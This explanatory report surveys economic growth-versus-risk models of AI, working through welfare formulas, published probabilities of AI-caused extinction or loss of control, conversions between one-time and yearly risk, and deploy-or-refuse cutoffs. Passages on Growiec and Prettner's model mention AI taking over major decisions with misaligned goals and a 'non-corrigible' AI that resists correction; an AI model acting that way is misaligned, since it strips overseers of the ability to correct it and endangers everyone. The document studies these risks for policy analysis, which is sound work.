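# How the optimal AI slowdown in growth-versus-risk models depends on the assumed probability of catastrophe

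## What a growth-versus-risk model contains

Growth-versus-risk models are economic models that weigh the potential benefits of advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly faster growth and sometimes longer lives, against the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Catastrophe means human extinction or, in some models, an irreversible loss of human control. Each model finds the course of action with the highest expected welfare: deploying the technology, running it for some years and then stopping, waiting before deploying it, or never deploying it.

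The pace of AI development that these models recommend depends on the assumed value of extra wealth and of a life, as well as on the probability of catastrophe. Different assumptions about those values lead to very different results. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, has a case where a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) has cases where one chance in ten thousand is too much. Jones cautions in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that his results neither predict nor prescribe anything.

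### The shared parts

Nearly all the models have a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for the whole of society. The planner ranks futures by a sum of this form:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, and u(c) is the welfare from a year at that level of consumption. S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to year t, and ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare. The planner calculates W with and without the AI and chooses the option with the higher W.

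Growth enters through c(t), consumption per person. Jones lets it grow by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it, and he also tries a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Growiec and Prettner use 1.75 percent without AI and rates from 5 to 40 percent with it. They reason that once machines can do all the work, output grows as fast as people can add computers and robots, and computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year.

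Risk enters through S(t). In the simplest models, S stays at 1 forever if the planner refuses AI, so refusing carries no risk. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner object that if any risky technology already exists, halting progress is dangerous too, and faster progress may shorten the period of exposure to that risk.

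These models set welfare after a catastrophe to zero. The choice of zero is arbitrary, but given that choice, welfare while people are alive must be above zero, or the planner would prefer extinction. The amount above zero is what a catastrophe destroys. In most of economics, adding a constant to everyone's welfare changes no decision, but here it changes the loss from a catastrophe and so strongly affects the planner's decisions.

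The discount rate affects how much value a catastrophe would destroy. At 1 percent a year, welfare a century away counts for 37 percent as much as welfare today; at 3 percent, it counts for 5 percent. A steady flow of welfare that lasts forever is worth 100 years of today's welfare at the lower rate and 33 years at the higher one. Growiec and Prettner use rates from 0.2 percent to 5 percent. They note that at zero, an endless human future has infinite value, so no finite period of riches that ends in certain extinction can make up for losing it. Published results also depend on whether the planner values total welfare or the average per person. With total welfare, the model subtracts population growth from the discount rate, so a 3 percent rate with a population growing by 1 percent a year works like a 2 percent rate.

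Some economists who use a planner in their models also see problems with it. Jones's planner treats a tenth of the population dying as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, since each person faces a 10 percent risk either way. He grants that many people feel these are very different, and that taking the feeling seriously could lead to more caution. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or heads of AI laboratories will probably make the real decision, and that they may be much more willing to take risks than the average person.

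### Curvature and the ceiling on welfare

Curvature, written γ by Jones and θ by Growiec and Prettner, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones's formula for yearly welfare is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

where ū is the constant that keeps life better than death. If today's average consumption counts as 1, the formula gives these gains in yearly welfare. A gain of 1 is worth about as much as a year's average consumption is worth to people at today's margin.

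| Curvature | Consumption doubles | It doubles again | Ten times today's level | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.30 | unlimited |
| γ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| γ = 3 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to yearly welfare, so enough growth can outweigh almost any loss. With γ = 2, the consumption term is −1/c, which approaches zero as c rises, so yearly welfare can never exceed ū. A tenfold rise in consumption delivers nine-tenths of the welfare gain that unlimited growth could provide.

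The ceiling sits 1/(γ−1) above today's level. That is half a unit at γ = 3 and 100 units at γ = 1.01, the value Jones uses as a stand-in for γ = 1. A ceiling 100 units away hardly matters. So although there is a ceiling only when γ is above 1, it comes down gradually as γ rises.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 for this parameter and say that most estimates from individual behaviour support them. But those estimates describe how people spread spending over their lives or respond to ordinary financial risk. The models use the same number for humanity's willingness to gamble with extinction, and it isn't obvious that one number fits both. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution. This assumption is probably the weakest part of the framework, and every model with this welfare formula shares it.

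### What a year of life is worth

The most a planner can gain depends on the curvature of the utility function, while the potential loss depends on the value of a year of life, which can be estimated from evidence. American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. Jones takes a 40-year-old with 40 more years to live, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Dividing that by annual consumption per person in the United States, about $40,000, gives 6.25. Jones rounds this to 6, so a year of life is worth six years of average consumption.

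In the formula, this value is yearly welfare divided by what a year's consumption is worth at the margin:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = ū · c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

If v is set to 6 at today's consumption, the constant ū is 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3. A planner with γ = 2 who gambles on unlimited wealth therefore risks 6 units of welfare a year to gain 1.

The value of a year of life also rises as people get richer, and it rises much faster when the curvature γ is higher. Once consumption has doubled, a year of life is worth 6.7 years of consumption if γ = 1, 13 if γ = 2 and 25.5 if γ = 3. Someone with γ = 2 who lives on half of today's average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. Jones therefore concludes that people in poor countries should be more willing to accept AI risk than people in rich ones.

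A toy model from Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, the draft of an article that came out three years later, puts these pieces together in one line. He calls it the "Russian roulette" model. A person can do research, which raises consumption by a proportion ḡ but kills the researcher with probability π, or can stop and keep today's consumption. Research is worth it, to a close approximation, when

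ḡ > v(c) · π/(1−π)

When v, the value of a year of life relative to consumption, is 6, a discovery that adds 2 percent to consumption justifies a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. If γ = 2, the same discovery justifies a risk of only about 0.15 percent after consumption has doubled. If γ is 1 or more, v keeps rising and society eventually stops accepting the risk. If γ is below 1, v need not rise, and society can keep accepting the risk forever.

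Growiec and Prettner do not calibrate their model to a value of life. They set welfare to zero at bare subsistence and measure consumption in multiples of it. Their published break-even risks fit a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year on Jones's figure for consumption. At that starting point, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption when curvature is 1, about 430 when it is 1.5, and about 47,000 when it is 2. Jones's planner values a year of life at 6 years of consumption at every curvature. Growiec and Prettner's planner therefore rejects tiny risks partly because welfare is bounded and partly because it starts with a value of life far above any that governments use.

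### Three questions, in three kinds of units

The simplest choice in these models is whether to deploy AI or refuse it. The catastrophe probability is treated as a one-time risk that humanity faces at the moment of deployment. The output is an acceptable-risk cutoff, the highest one-time risk, expressed as a percentage, at which deploying is still better than refusing.

A planner can also ask how long to run a risky technology. The probability then enters the model as an annual hazard, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. Each further year brings growth and another chance of catastrophe. According to a summary of Jones's 2023 lecture for Princeton's Markus' Academy, the rule is to use AI until the value of the lives lost at the margin exceeds the gain from growth. Population size and the discount rate do not affect the answer in this model because they scale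 the gain and the loss equally.

To choose how long to delay deployment for safety, the planner also needs to know how fast the risk falls during the delay. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer that paused at once would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep the later risk under the chosen ceiling, but its lead over rivals allows 12. Jones left delay out of his calculations, but he wrote that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and then choose whether to deploy.

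A cutoff of 5 percent, a run of five years and a delay of twelve months cannot be compared as measures of caution until they are converted to a common scale. The notation makes mistakes easy. Jones's working paper uses δ for the annual hazard in one model and for the one-time risk in the other. A δ of 1 percent therefore means a 33 percent chance of extinction over 40 years in the first model, but a single 1 percent chance in the second. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a third quantity, cumulative hazard, in which a 75 percent probability of catastrophe appears as log 4, or about 1.39.

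### Where the models came from

The framework grew out of work on health spending. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), sought to explain why health care had grown from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They argued that as people get richer, they gain less and less from a third car or another television, while an extra year of life keeps its value. Their model already includes the constant in the welfare formula and assigns zero to death. *Life and Growth* (2016) applied the same approach to research that can kill, and found that the best rate of consumption growth may fall "all the way to zero". Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, moved from deaths to extinction and described a "time of perils", in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.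 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Jones's version growth only competes with safety for researchers, whereas in Aschenbrenner's it can itself raise the danger, though speeding through the dangerous years may still be safer. Jones applied the framework to AI in a 2023 working paper, which became *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). His revision notes, on the web page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, record that he rebuilt the second of its two models in April 2024, so figures from the working paper may not match the article. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the $10 million value of a life to calculate that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Growiec and Prettner's paper and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's new version of *Existential risk and growth* appeared the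 same year. Several 2026 papers study the length of pauses and the behaviour of rivals. One of them, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds in its baseline that a leading developer can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

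## Choosing a probability and putting it in the model's units

The user of a growth-versus-risk model has to supply the probability of catastrophe, because the model does not estimate it. Growiec and Prettner found that published guesses run from zero to almost 100 percent, and declined to pick one. Most of those guesses are also for a different quantity from the one the models use, so the user has to convert the chosen number. The conversion can matter as much as the choice. A published 5 percent can correctly enter a model as 10 percent or as 0.07 percent a year, and people can easily enter it by mistake as 5 percent a year.

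### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the question people usually quote, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify a date or how hard anyone tries to prevent the outcome.

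AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports an October 2023 sample of 2,778 researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 1,321 who answered the general question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the individual answers and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

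The latest round went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 respondents. The median on the general question had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey drew its sample.

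The doubling of the median doesn't necessarily reflect a large change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift can probably move a median from 5 to 10 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the question is framed. The low response rate may also bias the results, since people who take the risk seriously may be more willing to fill in the form.

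The gap between median and mean matters more for the models. In a deploy-or-refuse model, the expected welfare from deploying falls linearly as the one-time risk rises, so a planner who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean. In the 2023 answers, the mean is 16 percent and the median is 5 percent.

Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers varied far less than the human researchers' did, but the models were probably trained on the published surveys, so their answers add little independent evidence.

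### Forecasters and named individuals

Forecasters have generally given lower probabilities than AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, was 0.38 percent. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, was 2.13 percent, compared with 12 percent among the tournament's AI specialists. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' figures for 2030 as 0.01 percent for catastrophe and 0.0001 percent for extinction.

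The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026, again for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. It gives separate median answers for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

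| Median expert, 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Growiec and Prettner also cite Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose users in March 2026 put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. They add that, according to the site that compiles these forecasts, the figure is probably too low because forecasters can't collect points for correctly predicting the end of the world. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

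The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much higher number in its published worked example, a 75 percent chance that humanity irreversibly loses control of AI during a takeoff at full speed. The takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figure is the considered judgement of a small group and isn't based on a survey. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses it as the starting point for its calibration.

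Growiec and Prettner take individuals' estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The estimates range from less than 0.01 percent, from the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to more than 95 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, gives 20 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25 percent, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks more than 80 percent. These numbers are second-hand, often from interviews, and the people listed were not necessarily answering the same question.

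Geoffrey Hinton's estimates show how much that can matter. The list has him at 50 percent. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate that chance. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the second covers only one outcome and one decade.

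### Extinction, loss of control and mass death

The models set welfare after a catastrophe to zero, so they fit extinction best, but most of the published figures cover something broader. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is for loss of control, which people might survive. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but Christiano gave no number.

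*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so if global institutions were destroyed, something else would still have to kill the survivors. The superforecasters seem to have reasoned similarly, since their 0.38 percent for extinction is less than a fifth of their 2.13 percent for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

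A planner can convert loss of control into an equivalent extinction risk by assuming how good life would be afterwards:

equivalent extinction risk = P × (1 − k)

where P is the probability of losing control and k is the welfare people would then have, as a share of what successful AI would have given them. If people kept half, a 20 percent chance of losing control would count as a 10 percent chance of extinction. If they would be better off dead, k is negative and the 20 percent counts for more than 20. Nobody has a good estimate of k, and entering a loss-of-control figure unchanged amounts to assuming that it is zero.

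The expert panel's figures need a different adjustment. Under Jones's rule for partial losses, a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe counts as a 1 percent chance of extinction if it would kill a tenth of humanity, and as a 10 percent chance if it would kill everyone. The panel's answers don't establish where in that range the right figure lies.

### By when?

A one-time risk in these models covers everything that ever goes wrong because of deployment, so a forecast for one decade is only a lower bound on it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). That forecast is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk over the following ninety years.

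Asking about a longer period can bring the estimates of people who seem to disagree closer together. In a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 forecasters and specialists debated the risk at length. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent among those worried about AI and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and widened the outcome to include large falls in population or very low wellbeing, the medians were 40 and 30 percent. Part of that convergence comes from the wider outcome, but in a model that counts harm over an endless future, the two groups would look far apart if the 2100 estimates were used and close together if the thousand-year estimates were used.

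Survey respondents do not seem to consider the time frame very carefully. According to IFLScience, AI Impacts' 2023 survey got the same 5 percent answer whether or not the question specified "within 100 years." Perhaps the researchers surveyed thought nearly all the danger falls within that period, but more likely many of them gave a general sense of the danger without calculating anything.

### Whether such AI arrives at all

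Some estimates include the possibility that nobody builds dangerously capable AI in the period. Others take its arrival as given. If all the risk comes from that AI, the two are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that AI arrives)

Someone who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and the chance that such AI arrives at 50 percent implies a 10 percent risk if it does arrive. With a 90 percent chance of arrival, the risk given arrival is 5.6 percent, and with a 20 percent chance it is 25 percent. A planner deciding whether to deploy AI that already exists should use the risk given arrival. The overall figure understates that risk, and the understatement grows as the estimated chance of arrival falls.

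Growiec and Prettner split the overall probability into four parts: p₁ that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ that well-aligned goals go wrong later and the AI resists correction. The total is

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄]

If the probabilities of arrival, takeover, misalignment and later failure are all 50 percent, the total probability of catastrophe is 19 percent. If arrival is certain and the other three probabilities are 30, 30 and 50 percent, the total is also about 20 percent. But the risk given arrival is 37.5 percent in the first case and 19.5 percent in the second. Growiec and Prettner made up these numbers as illustrations that match well-known estimates, and they ask readers not to attribute the component probabilities to anyone.

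Their own welfare model starts at the moment of takeover, so the probability compared with its results should strictly be conditional on takeover as well as arrival. That probability is 75 percent in the first case and 65 percent in the second, so two people who both say "about 20 percent" would be entering numbers more than three times as high.

The arrival probability has to cover the same period as the risk estimate, and it is hard to find one that people agree on. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but the even-odds date for automating every occupation was 2098. Dividing a risk estimate for the period to 2050 by the arrival probability for that period would therefore give very different answers under the two definitions.

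In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, from machines that outperform humans at everything, assuming such machines exist. Between 41 and 51 percent gave more than 10 percent to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, depending on the wording. If the danger came only from such machines, assuming they exist should have raised the answers. It seems to have lowered them slightly, which is a reason not to trust any conversion of survey answers to the nearest percentage point.

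When some risk of catastrophe remains without advanced AI, the planner should use only the risk that advanced AI adds. The expert panel put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress, so rapid progress adds 8 percentage points. A model that assumes no risk without advanced AI would attribute all 10 points to going ahead.

### From a total to a yearly hazard

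Models that ask how long to run AI need an annual hazard. If the hazard δ is constant, a total probability P over T years converts as

δ = −ln(1 − P) / T

A total risk of 10 percent corresponds to a hazard of about 1.05 percent a year over 10 years, or 0.26 percent a year over 40. Dividing the total by the number of years gives nearly the same answer when the total is small, but the result is much too low when the total is large. A 95 percent risk over 10 years corresponds to a hazard of about 30 percent a year. Dividing by ten gives 9.5 percent a year, which adds up to only a 61 percent risk over the decade.

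The worst mistake is to enter a century-long probability as a yearly hazard. Suppose someone believes the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10 percent and sets δ to 10 percent a year. That value implies a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within 10 years and a 98 percent chance within 40. The right value, spread over the 74 years from 2026, is 0.14 percent a year, about seventy times smaller. With the wrong value, the model's optimal policy will be to stop almost at once, and the person running it may wrongly conclude that their own modest estimate implies an urgent halt.

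A subtler error is to leave the hazard on too long. Someone who thinks the danger lasts ten years, with a 10 percent total probability of catastrophe, should enter 1.05 percent a year for those ten years and close to zero after that. If the model keeps 1.05 percent a year for 40 years, the total becomes 34 percent.

Real hazards are unlikely to be constant. The expert panel's medians for rapid progress imply a hazard of roughly 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about half that for the rest of the century. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk over 18 months averages 7.7 percent a month, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts three-quarters of that risk in the last three months of the takeoff. For a planner deciding when to stop, the difference in how these two hazards change over time matters as much as the difference in their totals.

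### Whether the estimate already includes a slowdown

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on how its author expects people to respond to the danger. If someone gives a low figure because they expect governments to step in, that figure already reflects a slowdown. A model that uses it as the risk at full speed, and then subtracts the reduction in risk from slowing down, counts that reduction twice.

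The AI Futures Project estimates the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. That regime therefore reduces the hazard by about 63 percent. If a planner mistakenly enters 40 percent as the full-speed risk and the model applies the same proportional cut to the hazard, the risk under regulation comes out at 17 percent, less than half the AI Futures Project's estimate.

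*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one of the few other sources that estimate risk both with and without safeguards. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, but only 5 with practical safeguards. The survey's threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far too low for these models, but the drop shows how much an assumption about safety effort can change an estimate.

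*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard, with the word "unimpeded" added. The mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in 2023. The gap should not be attributed entirely to the added word, because people who go to an event about AI risk are a self-selected group and they answered more than two years later.

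The AI Impacts question and the expert panel's scenarios don't specify any policy, so respondents have to supply their own assumptions, which probably include some restraint. The median expert on the panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The resulting estimates of catastrophe suit a model of whether to deploy under the policies people expect. They are probably too low to use as the full-speed risk in a model that compares full speed with a pause, and nobody has measured by how much.

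### The test probabilities

The test probabilities 0.5, 1, 5, 20, 50 and 95 percent span most of the published range. Running a model at each one shows where its recommendation changes, so readers don't first have to decide which estimate is right. The table lists estimates as published, so converting them to a model's units may move them to another row. For example, if such AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent becomes a 1.9 percent risk given that it arrives.

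| Test probability | Published estimates nearby | Yearly hazard if spread over 10 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2100: 0.38% | 0.05% | 0.013% |
| 1% | Expert panel in 2026, more than a tenth of humanity killed by 2050, slow progress: 1% | 0.10% | 0.025% |
| 5% | AI researchers' median in 2023: 5%; expert panel, by 2050, rapid progress: 5% | 0.51% | 0.13% |
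| 20% | AI researchers' means: 16.2% and 18.3%; Bengio: 20%; Samotsvety, takeover by 2100: 25% | 2.2% | 0.56% |
| 50% | Hinton on the PauseAI list: 50%; AI Futures Project with risk caps: 40% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| 95% | Yudkowsky: above 95%; Hendrycks: above 80% | 30% | 7.5% |

Two often-quoted estimates fall between the test probabilities. The first, 10 percent, is the researchers' latest median, the expert panel's figure for 2100 with rapid progress, and Hinton's figure for the next decade. Readers who start from it should look at the results for both 5 and 20 percent. The second is the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, which falls between 50 and 95 percent. LeCun's figure is at least fifty times lower than the smallest test probability.

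## Deploy or refuse: finding the highest acceptable risk

The simplest way to use a catastrophe probability, once it is in the right units, is to compare it with a cutoff for acceptable risk. The second model in Jones's working paper calculates this cutoff. His first model needs an annual hazard as an input, and he admits that the values he tried, 1 and 2 percent, are "completely made up". The second model doesn't need an assumed hazard, but the user has to judge whether the real risk is above the cutoff.

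### Deriving the cutoff

In the second model, all the danger comes at the moment of deployment. With probability δ everyone dies at once. With probability 1 − δ humanity survives and AI poses no further risk. Welfare after extinction is zero, so the expected welfare from deploying is (1 − δ) times the welfare that successful AI would bring. The planner deploys if

U(without) < (1 − δ) · U(with)

and the cutoff is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

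δ* = 1 − U(without) / U(with)

The cutoff is therefore the gain from successful AI as a share of total welfare if AI succeeds. If AI accounts for a twentieth of that welfare, the planner accepts a risk of up to one in twenty.

To calculate U, Jones adds up the yearly welfare of everyone alive, now and in the future, and discounts it. Population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m, and consumption per person grows at the rate g. When the curvature γ is above 1, and with today's population and consumption both set to 1, the sum is

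U = [v + 1/(γ−1)] / r − [1/(γ−1)] / [r + (γ−1)g], where r = ρ − b + m

Here v is the value of a year of life today, and r is the discount rate adjusted for population growth. The term v + 1/(γ−1) is the ceiling on yearly welfare, and dividing it by r gives the total welfare from staying at that ceiling forever.

The term after the minus sign is the welfare people miss because they have not yet reached the ceiling. They start 1/(γ−1) below it, and the gap shrinks at a rate of (γ−1)g a year. If AI speeds up growth, the gap closes sooner and the term gets smaller. When AI has no effect on mortality, this is the only way it can raise U.

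### The baseline case

In the baseline case, γ = 2 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. The discount rate minus the birth rate, ρ − b, is 1 percent. Mortality is also 1 percent a year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it.

The adjusted discount rate r is then 2 percent and the ceiling on yearly welfare is 6 + 1 = 7, so living at the ceiling forever has a value of 7/0.02 = 350. The gap below the ceiling lowers this value by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and by 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.33 with AI.

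U(without) = 350 − 25 = 325

U(with) = 350 − 8.33 = 341.67

δ* = 1 − 325/341.67 = 4.9 percent

Measured in years of today's average consumption for each person now alive, successful AI is worth about 17 years and extinction would destroy about 342. After a century of 10 percent growth, people would consume about 22,000 times as much as today, compared with about 7 times as much without AI. The gain is still small because, with γ = 2, nearly all of that extra consumption adds almost nothing to welfare. Even unlimited wealth would raise the cutoff only to 7.1 percent.

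The next table applies the baseline to the test probabilities.

| One-time risk | Expected welfare from deploying | Compared with refusing (325) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 340.0 | +15.0 | Deploy |
| 1% | 338.3 | +13.3 | Deploy |
| 5% | 324.6 | −0.4 | Refuse |
| 20% | 273.3 | −51.7 | Refuse |
| 50% | 170.8 | −154.2 | Refuse |
| 95% | 17.1 | −307.9 | Refuse |

The recommendation changes abruptly between 1 and 5 percent. The planner should deploy at 4.8 percent but refuse at 5 percent, and no survey or forecast can distinguish those two probabilities. The median answer of AI researchers in 2023 was 5 percent, almost exactly on the cutoff, and a respondent who rounded 4 up to 5 would have crossed it.

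A wrong choice loses little when the true risk is close to the cutoff, though. Deploying at a true risk of 5 percent loses 0.4 units, or about five months of consumption per person. The losses are large when the estimate is far from the true risk. Deploying at a true risk of 20 percent loses about 52 years of consumption per person, while refusing an AI with a true risk of 0.5 percent gives up 15 years.

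The cutoff is also uncertain by more than 0.2 percentage points. The 4.9 percent figure comes from the 2023 working paper, and Jones published a revised version of the model in 2024. In SIEPR's article from that year, he puts the corresponding figure at 4 percent. Using 4 percent would not change any row of the table, but it would reverse the advice for someone who estimates the risk at 4.5 percent.

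### Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question, but their model starts when AI takes over the main decisions. If the planner refuses, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year forever with no risk of extinction. If the planner goes ahead, there is a probability p₃ that the AI's goals are misaligned and everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, consumption grows much faster. The cutoff is again one minus the ratio of the two welfare totals.

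The baseline in Growiec and Prettner's April 2026 version assumes a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year with AI. The highest acceptable risk is then 0.28 percent, so the planner refuses to deploy AI at every probability tested. One passage gives the figure as 0.0028 percent, but the paper's summary has 0.28 percent and the formula confirms it. According to Growiec's web page, the paper has since appeared in *Economic Modelling*. Growiec and Prettner posted their replication files in May 2026.

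The cutoff depends heavily on curvature. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction for AI growth of 30 percent a year. The values come from their formula with today's consumption set at 47,000 times subsistence, which reproduces their published results.

| Curvature | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.7 | Undefined | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
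| θ = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| θ = 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

With θ = 0.7, yearly welfare rises so fast with consumption that total welfare with AI is infinite, so any chance of getting it outweighs the loss of everything else. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, total welfare without AI is also infinite, so the two totals can't be compared.

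A more patient planner accepts more risk when θ = 1 but less when θ is 1.5 or 2. When θ = 1, growth keeps adding to welfare forever, so giving more weight to the distant future makes that growth worth more risk. When θ is 1.5 or 2, utility nears its ceiling fairly soon with or without AI, so most of AI's benefit comes early, but extinction destroys the whole future.

The growth rate affects the cutoff much less than curvature does. With θ = 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, raising AI growth from 5 to 40 percent a year moves the cutoff only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent. With θ = 1, the same change moves it from 9 to 53 percent.

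An earlier version of the paper used a curvature of θ = 2 as its baseline and reported a cutoff of one in a hundred thousand. Changing the baseline to θ = 1.5 raised the cutoff about 280-fold. Both values of θ fall within the range the paper describes as reasonable, so a reader who sees either cutoff without its θ learns very little about what the model supports.

### Catastrophe that comes later

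Jones assumes that a catastrophe happens at once or never. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "non-corrigible" AI, which starts out well aligned but later goes wrong and resists correction. Its goals may no longer fit new circumstances, or its actions may have unforeseen side effects. In their main example, such an AI causes extinction after 50 years. With the risk of immediate extinction fixed at 0.003 percent, they find that the highest acceptable probability that the AI is non-corrigible, p₄, is 1.2 percent.

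That is about four times the cutoff for immediate extinction, and the difference comes almost entirely from discounting. At 3 percent a year, welfare 50 years from now counts for 22 percent as much as welfare today. When θ is above 1, a probability p of extinction after T years is roughly equivalent to an immediate risk of

p · e^(−ρT)

and 1.2 percent times 0.22 is close to 0.28 percent. The same rule explains another of their results, that the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At 3 percent a year, welfare 196 years away counts for only 0.28 percent as much as today's.

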